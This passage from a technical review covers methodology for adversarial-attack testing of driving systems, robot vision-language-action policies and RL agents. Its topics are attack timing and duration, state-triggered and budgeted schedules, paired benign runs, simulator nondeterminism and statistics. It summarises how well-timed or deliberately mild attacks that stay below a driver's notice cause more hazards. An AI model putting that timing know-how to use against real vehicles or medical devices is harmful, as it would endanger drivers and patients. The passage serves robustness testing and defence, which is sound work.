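Whether an always-on attack is the worst case depends on what the attack changes. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested this with ordinary disturbances. Ten robot models carried out chains of instructions in simulation under three conditions: with no change, with a change in place from the start of one instruction, and with the same change arriving while the arm was moving. Changes to what the robot saw, such as sensor noise, reduced success by 5.4 percentage points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were present from the start. Timing made no detectable difference when the change was a moved object or a push to the arm. In a smaller exploratory test, revising the instruction reduced success by about 9 points more when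 it happened mid-motion.

Robots probably performed better when their view changed late because less of the task remained. When Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the model's memory to the start of the instruction but kept the changed view, the benefit disappeared for all ten models.

When an attack starts can also affect whether a defence detects it. A check that compares successive readings can detect the sudden jump when an attack starts partway through a run, but an attack present from the beginning produces no jump. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) therefore tested drones with both kinds of start. For one class of attack, the defence rejected every attacked reading either way, and the start time affected only how long the drones had to rely on substitute data.

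Fixed times make it easy to compare one factor at a time. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, tested controllers for an artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and doses insulin. They combined 3 start times, 3 durations, 7 initial blood-sugar levels and 14 attack values, which gives

$$3 \times 3 \times 7 \times 14 = 882$$

runs per simulated patient, or 17,640 for 20 patients. Each run covered 12.5 hours in five-minute steps and contained one attack. Blood sugar left the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL in 6,545 runs, or about 37%.

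The 37% applies only to the grid and does not estimate a patient's risk, because real attackers would not choose every combination equally often. Three start times also leave long stretches of a 12.5-hour run untested. In vehicle tests, an attack at a fixed time reaches faster and slower cars in different situations. After 20 seconds, for example, a car averaging 15 metres per second is 30 metres ahead of one driving 10% slower.

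### The OpenPilot timing study

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) has the clearest data on how an attack's start time and duration together affect its outcome. The researchers ran OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator and tampered with its steering, acceleration and braking. In each 50-second run, the car approached another vehicle at 60 mph. A hazard meant following too closely, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane. Runs without an attack produced no hazards.

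The researchers plotted each attack on acceleration by its start time and duration. Attacks that began before about 24 or 25 seconds into the run never caused a hazard, even at the longest duration plotted, 2.5 seconds. Later attacks caused one only if they lasted at least 1.5 seconds.

The map shows why the hazard rate under a random schedule depends so much on the range of times sampled. Suppose attacks cause a hazard only when they start after 25 seconds and last at least 1.5 seconds, and always do so then. Zhou and colleagues drew start times evenly from 5 to 40 seconds and durations from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. About 43% of the start times and half of the durations would be dangerous, so the hazard rate would be about 21%. If they had drawn start times only up to 25 seconds, the rate would have been zero for the same car and the same attack.

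A trigger avoids this dependence on the clock. In the OpenPilot study, the attack started when the car's state made a particular action dangerous. For instance, accelerating is dangerous when the car is close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it. The researchers compared four attack schedules, all with a simulated driver who could intervene.

| Start | Duration | Hazards | Accidents | Average time-to-hazard |
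|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | 39.8% | 22.9% | 1.61 s |
| Random | 2.5 s | 53.5% | 35.8% | 1.49 s |
| Triggered | Random, 0.5–2.5 s | 26.9% | 23.1% | 1.92 s |
| Triggered | Set by the car's state | 83.4% | 44.5% | 2.43 s |

Other results in the table complicate the study's 83.4% figure. When attack durations were random, triggered starts caused fewer hazards than random starts, even though the two schedules were otherwise identical. Perhaps the trigger fired as soon as the situation became risky, which was too early for a short attack to cause harm.

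The large increase came when the car's state also determined the duration. That schedule also adapted the strength of the tampering to the situation, unlike the other three. Without this adaptation, attacks with both start and duration set by the car's state still caused hazards in 76.6% of runs, so most of the rise from 26.9% seems to come from the duration.

The triggered schedule's advantage is also much smaller for accidents than for hazards. The schedule caused accidents in 44.5% of runs, against 35.8% for random starts lasting 2.5 seconds. Many of its hazards were needless stops, and nothing in these scenarios hit the stopped car from behind. The simulation also left out automatic emergency braking and the safety checks in the car's interface hardware, so the rates are for the 2022 software on its own.

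### Time-to-hazard and the driver's reaction

Time-to-hazard runs from the activation of the attack to the first hazardous state. It is the time available to everything that might prevent the harm. If someone or something notices the attack after $t_{\text{notice}}$ seconds, takes $t_{\text{react}}$ to respond and needs $t_{\text{correct}}$ for the correction to work, the system stays safe only if

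$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{correct}} < \text{time-to-hazard}.$$

Zhou and colleagues set the simulated driver's reaction time at 2.5 seconds, an average from earlier research. Triggered attacks on steering alone, without the adapted strength, caused a hazard after 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and the driver prevented none of these hazards. Attacks on acceleration took 3.3 seconds to cause one, and the driver prevented 83% of the original hazards, but the driver's hard braking often created new ones, such as a car standing still in its lane.

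A long time-to-hazard helps only if the driver notices the attack. With the adapted strength, attacks on acceleration took 5.0 seconds to cause a hazard, twice the driver's assumed reaction time. But the tampering was too mild for the simulated driver to notice, and the driver prevented only one hazard across all 1,440 runs.

The 2.5-second reaction time is an assumption that a tester can vary. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reran its simulations with reaction times from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds, using 360 runs for each. For errors in the path's curvature, which affect steering, drivers prevented 77.5% of accidents at 1.0 second, 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40.0% at 3.5 seconds.

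Event logs can show how little time a driver has to react. In one run by Gaber and colleagues, a stationary attacker broadcast a false speed. The software in the car behind responded by requesting 18 metres per second at 402.21 seconds, and the car hit the attacker at 404.20 seconds. The roughly two seconds between the request and the crash were shorter than the assumed reaction time, so even a driver who noticed immediately would have reacted too late.

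Studies define "reaction time" differently. In the OpenPilot study, it is the time a driver takes to react, so a shorter time is safer. In *KnowSafe*, it is the time between the prediction of a hazard and the hazard itself, so a longer time is safer.

Average time-to-hazard is also easy to misread because it leaves out every run that stayed safe. The fully triggered schedule had the longest average in the table even though it was the most harmful. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its success with attacks on acceleration, which take longer to cause a hazard. A fairer comparison plots the share of all runs, including safe ones, that have reached a hazard by each moment.

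Some hazards arrive so quickly that no system could prevent them, so we learn little about the model by counting them. For attacks by another vehicle, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets the start at the earliest moment from which the attacker's behaviour remains observable for a required number of steps. It keeps a scenario only if a driver who reacts from that moment could avoid the harm.

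### How long is long enough?

An attack that hides something from a car has to last until the car can no longer respond in time. The required duration depends on when the attack starts and what the car has stored in memory.

The car in the stop-sign example has about 15 frames to register the sign before it must brake. If an attack starts at the first of these frames and hides the sign completely, it has to last 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds, because that leaves only three frames and the tracker needs four detections to register the sign. If the attack starts 0.2 seconds later, the tracker has already registered the sign and keeps it for forty missed frames, so the attack has to last two seconds. By then the car has braked to about 5 metres per second.

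*RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) varied the attack's duration on a real vehicle, a small laboratory car on an indoor track. The attack covered the stop sign in the camera's view. It started only after the car had detected the sign steadily, and a short pause after each attack kept another from starting immediately. A stop counted as successful only if the car braked within a set distance, so late braking was a failure.

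| Duration | Frames without a detection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1.0 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3.0 s | 48–58 | 100% |

Steady detection before the attack did not protect this car as it would protect the one in the stop-sign example, because this car did not keep the sign in memory for as long. Starting the attack after detection is therefore a harder test for a system with a shorter memory. Testing attacks that start before and after detection would show how much protection the memory provides.

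Duration had this effect only when the attack was strong enough. In preliminary runs with 30% or 60% of the sign covered, the car still detected the sign occasionally and always braked in time. Covering 90% or more made it fail every time. A test at 60% would therefore have shown no effect of duration.

In the main trials Tsai and colleagues drew the duration at random between 0.5 and 3.0 seconds. The car made all 30 stops without an attack and 5 of 30 with one. Drawing straight lines between the success rates in the table predicts that about 90% of such attacks would succeed, close to the 83% observed. That figure belongs to the chosen range, and a range of 0.5 to 1.0 seconds would have given roughly 70%. With a defence that corrected the distance estimate, the car made 24 of 30 stops, and most of the remaining failures came from three-second attacks. (The paper also describes ten runs per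 condition with two stops in each, which would make 20 stops, so the exact sample size is uncertain.)

Tsai and colleagues conclude that resilience depends on the attack's duration relative to the car's reaction time. This relative measure applies to other systems better than a duration in seconds does, because half a second matters to a car approaching a stop sign, while the artificial pancreas acts only once every five minutes.

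### A few moments under a budget

A trigger represents the tester's theory of when the system is vulnerable. The alternative is to give the attacker a limited number of time steps and search for the most damaging ones. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, posed this as an optimisation problem for game-playing agents that learn by trial and error from a reward $r_t$. At step $t$ the attacker sets $b_t=1$ to attack or $b_t=0$ to wait, and the agent receives $s_t + b_t\delta_t$ in place of its true observation $s_t$. The attacker solves

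$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad b_t\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t \le \Gamma,$$

where $T$ is the length of the run and the budget $\Gamma$ is much smaller than $T$.

Trying every schedule soon becomes impossible. There are about 83 billion ways to choose 5 steps out of 400, and each attack changes the states in which the later ones take place. Lin and colleagues used a shortcut based on how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst,

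$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a\mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$. The attacker acts only when $c$ exceeds a threshold. In the game Pong, the preference is strong when the ball is close to the paddle and weak when it is far away. Across five Atari games, attacking about a quarter of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

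An agent can strongly prefer one action even when a wrong one would do little harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this when they attacked a simulated racing car whenever its preference was strong. The rule favoured straight stretches of road, where the agent earned most of its reward by driving fast. Their own method predicted where each possible attack would leave the car a few steps later and attacked only if the predicted damage was large enough, which led it to attack in the corners. Attacking one step this way had the same effect as attacking about 80 of 400 steps under the preference rule. In Pong and Breakout, two attacked steps were enough, compared with six and five respectively under that rule.

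These results assume a powerful attacker. Sun and colleagues' attacker knew the agent's policy, could predict the next states, and could make the agent take almost any action at the chosen step. They predicted which moments were critical correctly 81.5% of the time. They also had to define danger for each task. In the racing game, for example, they used distance from the centre of the road. A second method learned the timing without such a definition and needed three attack steps in Pong and Breakout.

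Later studies applied the idea to driving in traffic and made collisions the attacker's goal. *Less is More* (2024) reports collision rates above 90% within three attacks in most tests of a left turn across traffic. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) kept the attack budget and used expert knowledge to train the attacker more efficiently. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that continuous attacks are unrealistic because the risk in driving is concentrated in a few critical moments. That is a good reason to test well-timed attacks, but a printed patch is a continuous attack that takes no extra effort to leave in place, so testers should base the attack budget on the threat model.

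The most recent of these studies, *STA* (Xiong and Chang, November 2026), includes the comparison with random timing that a tester would want. *STA* tested driving policies in CARLA in runs of at most 50 steps and allowed 30 attacked steps in each. The attack replaced one of the policy's inputs, such as the camera image, with a version ten steps old. The attacker could see the policy's actions but not its internals. In the table, three of the policies are named after their training methods, and the fourth uses a vision-language model. The last column is an earlier method that also learns when to attack but alters the content of the inputs.

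| Policy | No attack | Old inputs, random timing | Old inputs, learned timing | Altered inputs, learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 35.6% | 16.8% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 18.2% | 16.8% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 18.6% | 32.2% |
| Vision-language | 2.0% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 2.0% |

The figures are collision rates. A tester who used only random timing would have judged all four policies robust to old inputs. PPO crashed less often with randomly timed attacks than without an attack, but the difference (10 collisions against 17 in 250 runs) could easily be chance. The learned attacker caused far more collisions while attacking fewer steps, 24 on average against almost 30. No single type of attack was the worst for every policy, since DARRL was more vulnerable to altered inputs than to old ones.

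It is less clear whether critical moments explain the difference. For the first three policies, the learned attacker also chose which input to delay, while the random one picked it by chance. The learned attacker may also have grouped its steps differently, since it can deliver them in one block. Thirty steps scattered at random over fifty form streaks of only about two and a half steps on average, and the policy receives a fresh input after each streak. A control attack using a block of the same length with a random start would separate the effect of choosing the right moment from the effect of attacking without a break.

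A tester who searches for the worst schedule should also rerun it with new random seeds and traffic. The search favours schedules that succeeded partly by chance in the runs it used, so the attack success rate measured on those runs is too high.

### Making a schedule repeatable

Another laboratory can repeat a schedule only if the report gives:

- the start in simulated time, with the length of a time step. Thirty steps last 1.5 seconds at 20 steps a second and 3 seconds at ten.
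- the exact condition for any trigger, how long it must hold, and whether the tester reads it from the simulator's true state or from the model's output. A defence that changes the model's output can otherwise change the start of the attack as well.
- the duration or the rule for stopping. In the OpenPilot study, the attack ended as soon as the driver intervened, so a slower driver also meant a longer attack.
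- the strength, and whether it changes during the window.
- the number of repetitions, the pause between them and the total budget.
- for random schedules, the ranges, the distribution and the values drawn for each run.
- the number of runs in which the trigger never fired, and how the results count them.

CALVIN-MAX is a good example of how to set triggers. Pakdamansavoji computes the start from the simulator's true state in the benign run, not from the outcome, so nobody can choose a moment because the robot happened to fail there. Runs that never reach the trigger still count toward the success rate, with their benign result. The change took effect in only 45% to 81% of the main cases, depending on the model, so the overall rate understates the harm in those cases. Reporting a separate success rate for them alongside the overall rate solves this. Later starts leave the robot fewer steps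 to finish its task, so the report should also state the time limit.

The benign run can determine only when the first attack window starts. Once the attack has changed the car's path, a state-based trigger for a second window will fire at a different time than in the benign run, or not at all. The logger therefore has to record when each window opened and closed. Tests with a learned attacker require the same record, along with the attacker's trained weights. The recorded times are enough to repeat the attack on the original model, but another model may be vulnerable at different times.

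## How can the effect of the attack be separated from everything else?

To measure the harm an attack adds, testers run each scenario with and without it and compare each pair of outcomes. They need the comparison because a car that crashes during an attack might have crashed anyway. On Sahu and colleagues' route, for example, Interfuser scored only 74 out of 100 without an attack.

### Pairing the runs

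The two runs in a pair have the same scenario, starting state, model, software, clock and random seed. The seed is a number the simulator uses to generate its random choices, such as which cars appear and when they change lanes. Pairing keeps difficult scenarios from distorting the comparison, because a hard junction is equally hard in both runs.

If the attack starts partway through, the runs should also be identical up to that point. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robot policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. In one run of each pair, the target moved, the camera shifted or something else changed suddenly while the arm was moving. The researchers recorded the robot's actions in the undisturbed run and replayed them in the other run until the moment of the change. Otherwise the arm might have approached the target from another side and been in a different position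 when the change happened. These changes were not attacks, but the method works for attacks too.

If the attack starts mid-run, the tester can also check that the two logs match line for line until the attack window opens. Any difference before then must come from something other than the attack.

Using the same seed for the benign and attacked runs does not guarantee the same traffic after the attack starts. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If the attacked car brakes late and another driver has to make an extra decision, that decision uses the next number and shifts all later draws by one. A pedestrian who stayed on the kerb in the benign run might then step out. Giving each road user a separate sequence reduces this problem.

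### Why the same seed can give different results

Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each of their driving tests ten times in CARLA and in another simulator, BeamNG. They fixed the seeds they could control and paused the simulation while the driving system computed. They checked whether the car stayed in its lane, kept its distance from other vehicles and fixed objects, and reached its destination. In one test, the car avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in another.

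In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) did the same with 128 scenarios in CARLA and 200 in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. They counted a result as changed if the number of any kind of infraction differed between runs, which is stricter than comparing passes and failures. The table combines the two studies, and each range runs from the most stable requirement checked to the least stable.

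| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests with changed results in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 0–40% |
| CARLA, TransFuser++ (end-to-end) | 128 | 31% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
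| MetaDrive, small trained network | 200 | 0% |

The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver, so the traffic and the more complicated road probably account for most of the difference. A difference of a few centimetres in the car's position rarely matters on an empty lane, but at a junction it can change which car goes first. Osikowicz and colleagues show a four-way stop where the car got through safely in one run, hit another car in a second, and got stuck facing that car in a third.

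The noise also depends on the model under test. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot varied less than Transfuser because its conventional controller smooths out small errors in the networks' outputs. A tester therefore can't assume that noise measured on one model applies to another, or to the same model with a defence added.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the scoring. In the least stable CARLA scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues tested, a bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier every time. The car's behaviour looked the same in each run, but the simulator recorded between zero and five collisions.

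Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, identified collisions and a heavily loaded computer as major causes of variation in CARLA. Newer evidence supports the finding about collisions. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and diverged afterwards. In such a scenario, a tester could rely on whether the first collision happened, but not on the score for the whole run. This rule does not always work, because the runs at the four-way stop diverged before any contact.

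The attack's own code adds to the computer's load, which is another reason to leave the injector running in the benign run.

Rounding is another source of variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A graphics card performs many additions at once, and their order can vary. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a ball rolling down a slope into a stack of 27 small cubes and compares where the cubes end up. The researchers fixed the seeds, turned off all deliberate randomness, and ran 16 copies of the scene at a time.

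Two simulators, Genesis and MJX, gave the same result every time. Isaac Lab repeated each batch of 16 exactly, but the cubes' positions differed between copies within the batch by 4.2 centimetres on average, about twice the width of a cube. In MuJoCo Playground, the copies within a batch agreed, but repeated batches differed by 1.4 centimetres. The best way to pair a benign run with an attacked one therefore depends on the simulator. In Isaac Lab, running the two side by side in one batch could add a difference unrelated to the attack, so separate batches would be safer. In MuJoCo Playground, running them in the same batch would be safer. These results come from one scene full of collisions on one graphics card. Bulat and colleagues found that Isaac Sim, which Isaac Lab is built on, repeated their robot runs exactly.

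Results can vary even in a repeatable simulator if the system under test behaves randomly. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical driving simulation 30 times, and the results varied even without sensor noise. One cause was the solver in the car's motion controller. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift system that assigns lifts using a randomised search, so it behaves differently from run to run even in a deterministic simulator. Robot policies that sample their actions at random also vary between runs unless the tester also fixes the policy's seed.

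### Comparing benign runs with benign runs

The simplest way to measure all this noise together is to repeat the benign run and analyse the second run as if it were the attacked one. Any "effect" that appears is noise, since neither run was attacked.

*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reran an unchanged setup with agents that carry out tasks on websites, and the outcome changed on 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks. The changes went both ways, with 4.9% to 7.6% of tasks in each direction, so the overall success rate moved by less than three points. Testers should compare an attack's effect on individual outcomes with the 12.1% to 14.3% that changed without one, and its effect on the success rate with the shift of less than three points.

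The rates in the simulator table are too high to use in a paired comparison, which depends on how often two runs disagree. In the table, a test counts as changed if even one of its ten runs differs. If a test fails at random 10% of the time, the chance that ten runs include both a pass and a failure is about 65%, but the chance that two runs disagree is only $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$.

Each test also needs the same number of attacked and benign runs. When Amini and colleagues ran each of Pylot's tests once, 19 failed the check on distance from other vehicles, but 66 failed when they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. Comparing the worst of ten attacked runs with a single benign run would therefore make an attack that did nothing look harmful.

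Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each as a check before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, that takes about 25 hours, which is feasible for most laboratories but not trivial.

Running one trained model repeatedly without an attack does not show how much the results would change if the model were retrained. MetaDrive was fully repeatable in tests by Osikowicz and colleagues. But when *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated an entire training experiment in MetaDrive, the share of drives that ended in catastrophe changed by about 7 to 8 percentage points. On the hardest setting, that share ranged from 0% to 48% across individual trained agents. This variation does not affect a claim about one deployed model, because its weights are fixed. Claiming that one training method resists attacks better than another requires testing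 several models trained with each method.

### What a hundred pairs can show

Suppose a tester runs 100 pairs and counts the outcomes as follows.

| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the attack** | 66 | 24 |
| **Fails without the attack** | 4 | 6 |

The system succeeds in $66+24=90$ benign runs and $66+4=70$ attacked runs. The drop in success is

$$\frac{(66+24)-(66+4)}{100}=\frac{24-4}{100}=20 \text{ percentage points.}$$

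The 66 cancels out, so the drop depends only on the pairs whose two runs ended differently. The failure rate under attack is $(24+6)/100=30\%$. The attack turned 24 of the 90 successful benign runs into failures, so its success rate among benign successes is $24/90=26.7\%$.

Robotics papers give all three numbers similar names. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the failure rate under attack, which is 30% here. *SABER* (2026) uses the drop in success, which is 20%. *DMT-Attack* (2026) counts failures only among tasks that succeeded without the attack, which gives 26.7%. The definitions differ more when the model is weak. If a robot fails half its tasks without an attack, an attack that does nothing has a success rate of 50% under the first definition.

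| Question | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail while under attack? | Failure rate under attack | 30% |
| How much failure does the attack add overall? | Drop in success | 20 points |
| How often does it spoil a run that would have worked? | Share of benign successes lost | 26.7% |

Policies can rank in a different order depending on whether they are compared by the drop in their success rate or by the share of successes they lose. Of the 14 policies in *LIBERO-MAX*, SmolVLA had the smallest drop when the scene changed, 11.0 percentage points. But it had succeeded in only 26.1% of the undisturbed runs, and it lost 56.1% of those successes, the largest share of any policy. MolmoAct2 had a larger drop, 13.4 points, but lost only 20.8% of its successes (1,336 of 6,427). Its drop would have been larger if it had not also gained 264 successes in tasks that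 it had failed without the change.

One weakness of the share of successes lost is that its denominator, the number of episodes that succeed without the attack, differs between models. In *DMT-Attack*, each combination of model and task set had 30 episodes, of which between 18 and 29 succeeded without the attack, so the rates describe different selections of tasks. The paper gives these counts, and other papers should too.

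The other weakness is that noise always raises this measure. Suppose benign repeats of the 100 runs also gave four changes in each direction. An attack with no effect would then appear to spoil 4 of 90 successful runs (4.4%), even though the success rate would not drop. The tester should report this benign figure next to the 26.7%.

Without benign repeats, the four pairs that succeeded only under attack give a rough estimate of the noise. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) uses such pairs this way for web agents. Of its 9,449 pairs with the same task and seed, 29.1% went from success to failure under attack and 5.5% went from failure to success. The 5.5% probably underestimates the noise, because the attack also makes a task that failed without it less likely to succeed on the second run. Some of those successes could also be real effects of the attack, since a car that stops needlessly may avoid a crash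 further down the road.

McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference. If the attack had no effect, each of the 28 pairs with different outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{28}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28}\approx 0.00018.$$

That is less than one in 5,000, so chance is a very poor explanation. The test does not measure how large the effect is. For $N$ pairs, with $n_{10}$ lost successes and $n_{01}$ gained ones, an approximate 95% interval for the drop is

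$$\frac{n_{10}-n_{01}}{N}\pm\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{n_{10}+n_{01}-\frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{N}}.$$

In the example this gives $20\pm9.6$ points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30.

Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, but runs of the same task tend to have similar results. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compared versions of a robot system on 20 tasks with five seeds each. It used McNemar's test but calculated its intervals by resampling the recorded pairs within each task, which keeps the mix of tasks constant. The resulting intervals apply to those 20 tasks and provide little information about performance on other tasks.

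The number of pairs a test needs depends on how often the two runs disagree. Let $D$ be the share of pairs with different outcomes and $\delta$ the drop the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

$$N\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D}+0.84\sqrt{D-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, gives 57 as the number of pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference. This formula gives the same number if 30% of pairs disagree. It gives 37 if there is no noise and the only pairs that disagree are the 20% changed by the attack, and 96 if 50% disagree. Many published robot comparisons use fewer runs than this, and the survey cites a warning that much of the field may be measuring noise.

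### When no run ends in harm

A test with no violations can still leave room for a high violation rate. If each run has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in ten independent runs is $(1-p)^{10}$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26.$$

In the stop-sign study, the original patches caused no violations in ten runs at each speed. At one-sided 95% confidence, this result allows a true violation rate of up to about 26% at each speed. Thirty runs without a violation would lower this limit to 9.5%, and getting it below 1% would take 299.

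Repeated runs count separately only if something varies between them. In a fully deterministic simulator, ten runs with the same starting state and seed all give the same result. The tester has to vary the starting position, traffic or lighting, and the result then applies to that range of variation.

### Would any disturbance have done the same?

A pair of runs can show that adding a patch caused harm, but not that the patch's design mattered. Covering part of a camera image with a random pattern might have had the same effect. To find out, testers add a matched control, a non-adversarial disturbance that matches the attack in some respect.

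Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used several such controls in *Beyond Patch Removal* to study what happens after an attack ends. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks. Their adversarial patch covered 5% of the image in both of the robot's cameras. Left on throughout, it reduced success from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long, a set of long tasks, and from 94% to 20% on another set, LIBERO-Goal. A patch of the same size with random content reduced success to 80% on the long tasks and had no clear effect on the others. So blocking part of the view could account for 11 of the 82 percentage points lost on the long tasks.

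A patch that stays on does harm in two ways, by giving the model misleading images and through earlier mistakes that have already put the arm in a bad position. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the bad position by removing the patch at a chosen moment and letting the unchanged model continue with clean images. They counted the run as recovered if the robot still completed the task in the remaining time.

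They counted the length of the attack from its onset, when the patch first had a sustained effect on the model's actions. At each step $t$ where the model plans new movements, they calculated

$$d_t=m\big(\pi(R(s_t)\oplus\delta)-\pi(R(s_t))\big).$$

Here $R(s_t)$ is the camera image in state $s_t$, $\oplus\,\delta$ adds the patch, $\pi$ is the model, and $m$ averages the absolute differences over the parts of the action. The threshold $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the same quantity for the random patch. Onset is the first step at which $d_t$ exceeds $\tau$ twice in a row, so a single odd action does not count. The median onset was at simulation step 10 on LIBERO-Goal and step 58 on LIBERO-Long, although the patch was present from the start.

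The researchers compared the attack with four conditions. One was a clean run, and another used the random patch. The other two had no patch at all. Instead, they added an error to the model's normal action,

$$\eta_t=\rho_t\,\frac{u_t}{m(u_t)},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the size of the error that the adversarial patch caused at the same point in the same task, and $u_t$ is a random direction. In the deviation-matched control, the direction changed each time the model planned. In the fixed-direction control, it stayed the same for the whole episode, so the errors kept pushing the arm the same way.

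The adversarial excess is the difference in recovery rate between a matched control $c$ and the attack after $k$ further rounds of planning,

$$E_c(k)=\text{SR}_c(k)-\text{SR}_{\text{adv}}(k).$$

### Saving and restoring a run

This comparison requires the tester to stop a run, save its state, and later continue from exactly the same point. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard snapshot does not save enough for this. It stores the positions and speeds of the objects but leaves out three things:

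- the command held inside the gripper's controller, which can change the first action after restoring by 0.148 on the model's normalised scale.
- the camera image and joint readings from the moment of saving, which the model needs for its next decision.
- variables that determine where some fixtures stand and how the scene looks. Without them, the brightness of a pixel can differ by up to 198 on a scale of 255, even though the saved physics is identical.

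Researchers who use the standard snapshot in an attack study could mistake any of these differences for lasting damage from the attack. Wu and colleagues saved the missing information too, then tested each saved state by restoring the run and continuing it without changes. They used only the states from which the run repeated every action, ended at the same step, and had the same outcome. This check is stronger than comparing images, because two runs can look alike at first and diverge later.

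### After the patch is gone

The table shows recovery rates when the disturbance ended five action chunks, or two seconds of movement, after it began. Each chunk is a batch of eight actions.

| Condition | What it has in common with the attack | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Fixed-direction error | Size of the errors, steady direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
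| Deviation-matched error | Size of the errors | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | Size and position of the patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Clean run | Only the time remaining | 100% | 100% |

On LIBERO-Long, the excess over the fixed-direction control was 50.7 points (95% interval 37.7 to 62.3), so an equally large error that pushed steadily in a random direction did far less damage than the attack. The robot succeeded in 100% of clean runs, which means it had enough time left to finish and could complete every episode in the comparison without interference.

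The harm grew over time. At onset, 77.9% of the attacked episodes on LIBERO-Long recovered, and one chunk later 70.7% did. On LIBERO-Goal, the excess over the fixed-direction control was about 3 points at onset and after one chunk, then rose to 17.4 after two and 46.1 after five. The arm had barely begun to move at onset in those tasks, so there was little for the attack to disrupt.

The number of LIBERO-Long episodes in the comparison fell from 77 at onset to 69 after five chunks, because the researchers dropped an episode if any of the conditions no longer had a valid state. The dropped episodes can't explain the decline in the recovery rate. The 36.2% is 25 recoveries in 69 episodes, and even if all eight dropped episodes had recovered, the rate would have been only 43%.

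Every failed run ran out of time. No object left the workspace, and the robot did not usually do anything irreversible. More of the attacked runs might have recovered with a longer time limit, so the 36.2% figure is specific to this benchmark's limit.

The controls do not show why the attack does more damage than they do. The fixed direction was random, so it might have twisted the wrist when moving the whole arm sideways would have done more damage. The patch's errors also depend on what the camera sees, and they can change as the task develops. The extra damage therefore includes everything the attacker gains by choosing harmful errors, and Wu and colleagues say their experiments do not identify the mechanism. They tested one type of patch, which they added directly to the images.

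A smaller test on the original OpenVLA, which chooses its actions differently, had a similar result. After five chunks, 3.0% of the attacked episodes recovered, compared with 42.4% of the episodes with the random patch. The test used only 33 episodes, and the interval for the 39.4-point difference runs from 24.2 to 57.6 points.

### How quickly a defence has to act

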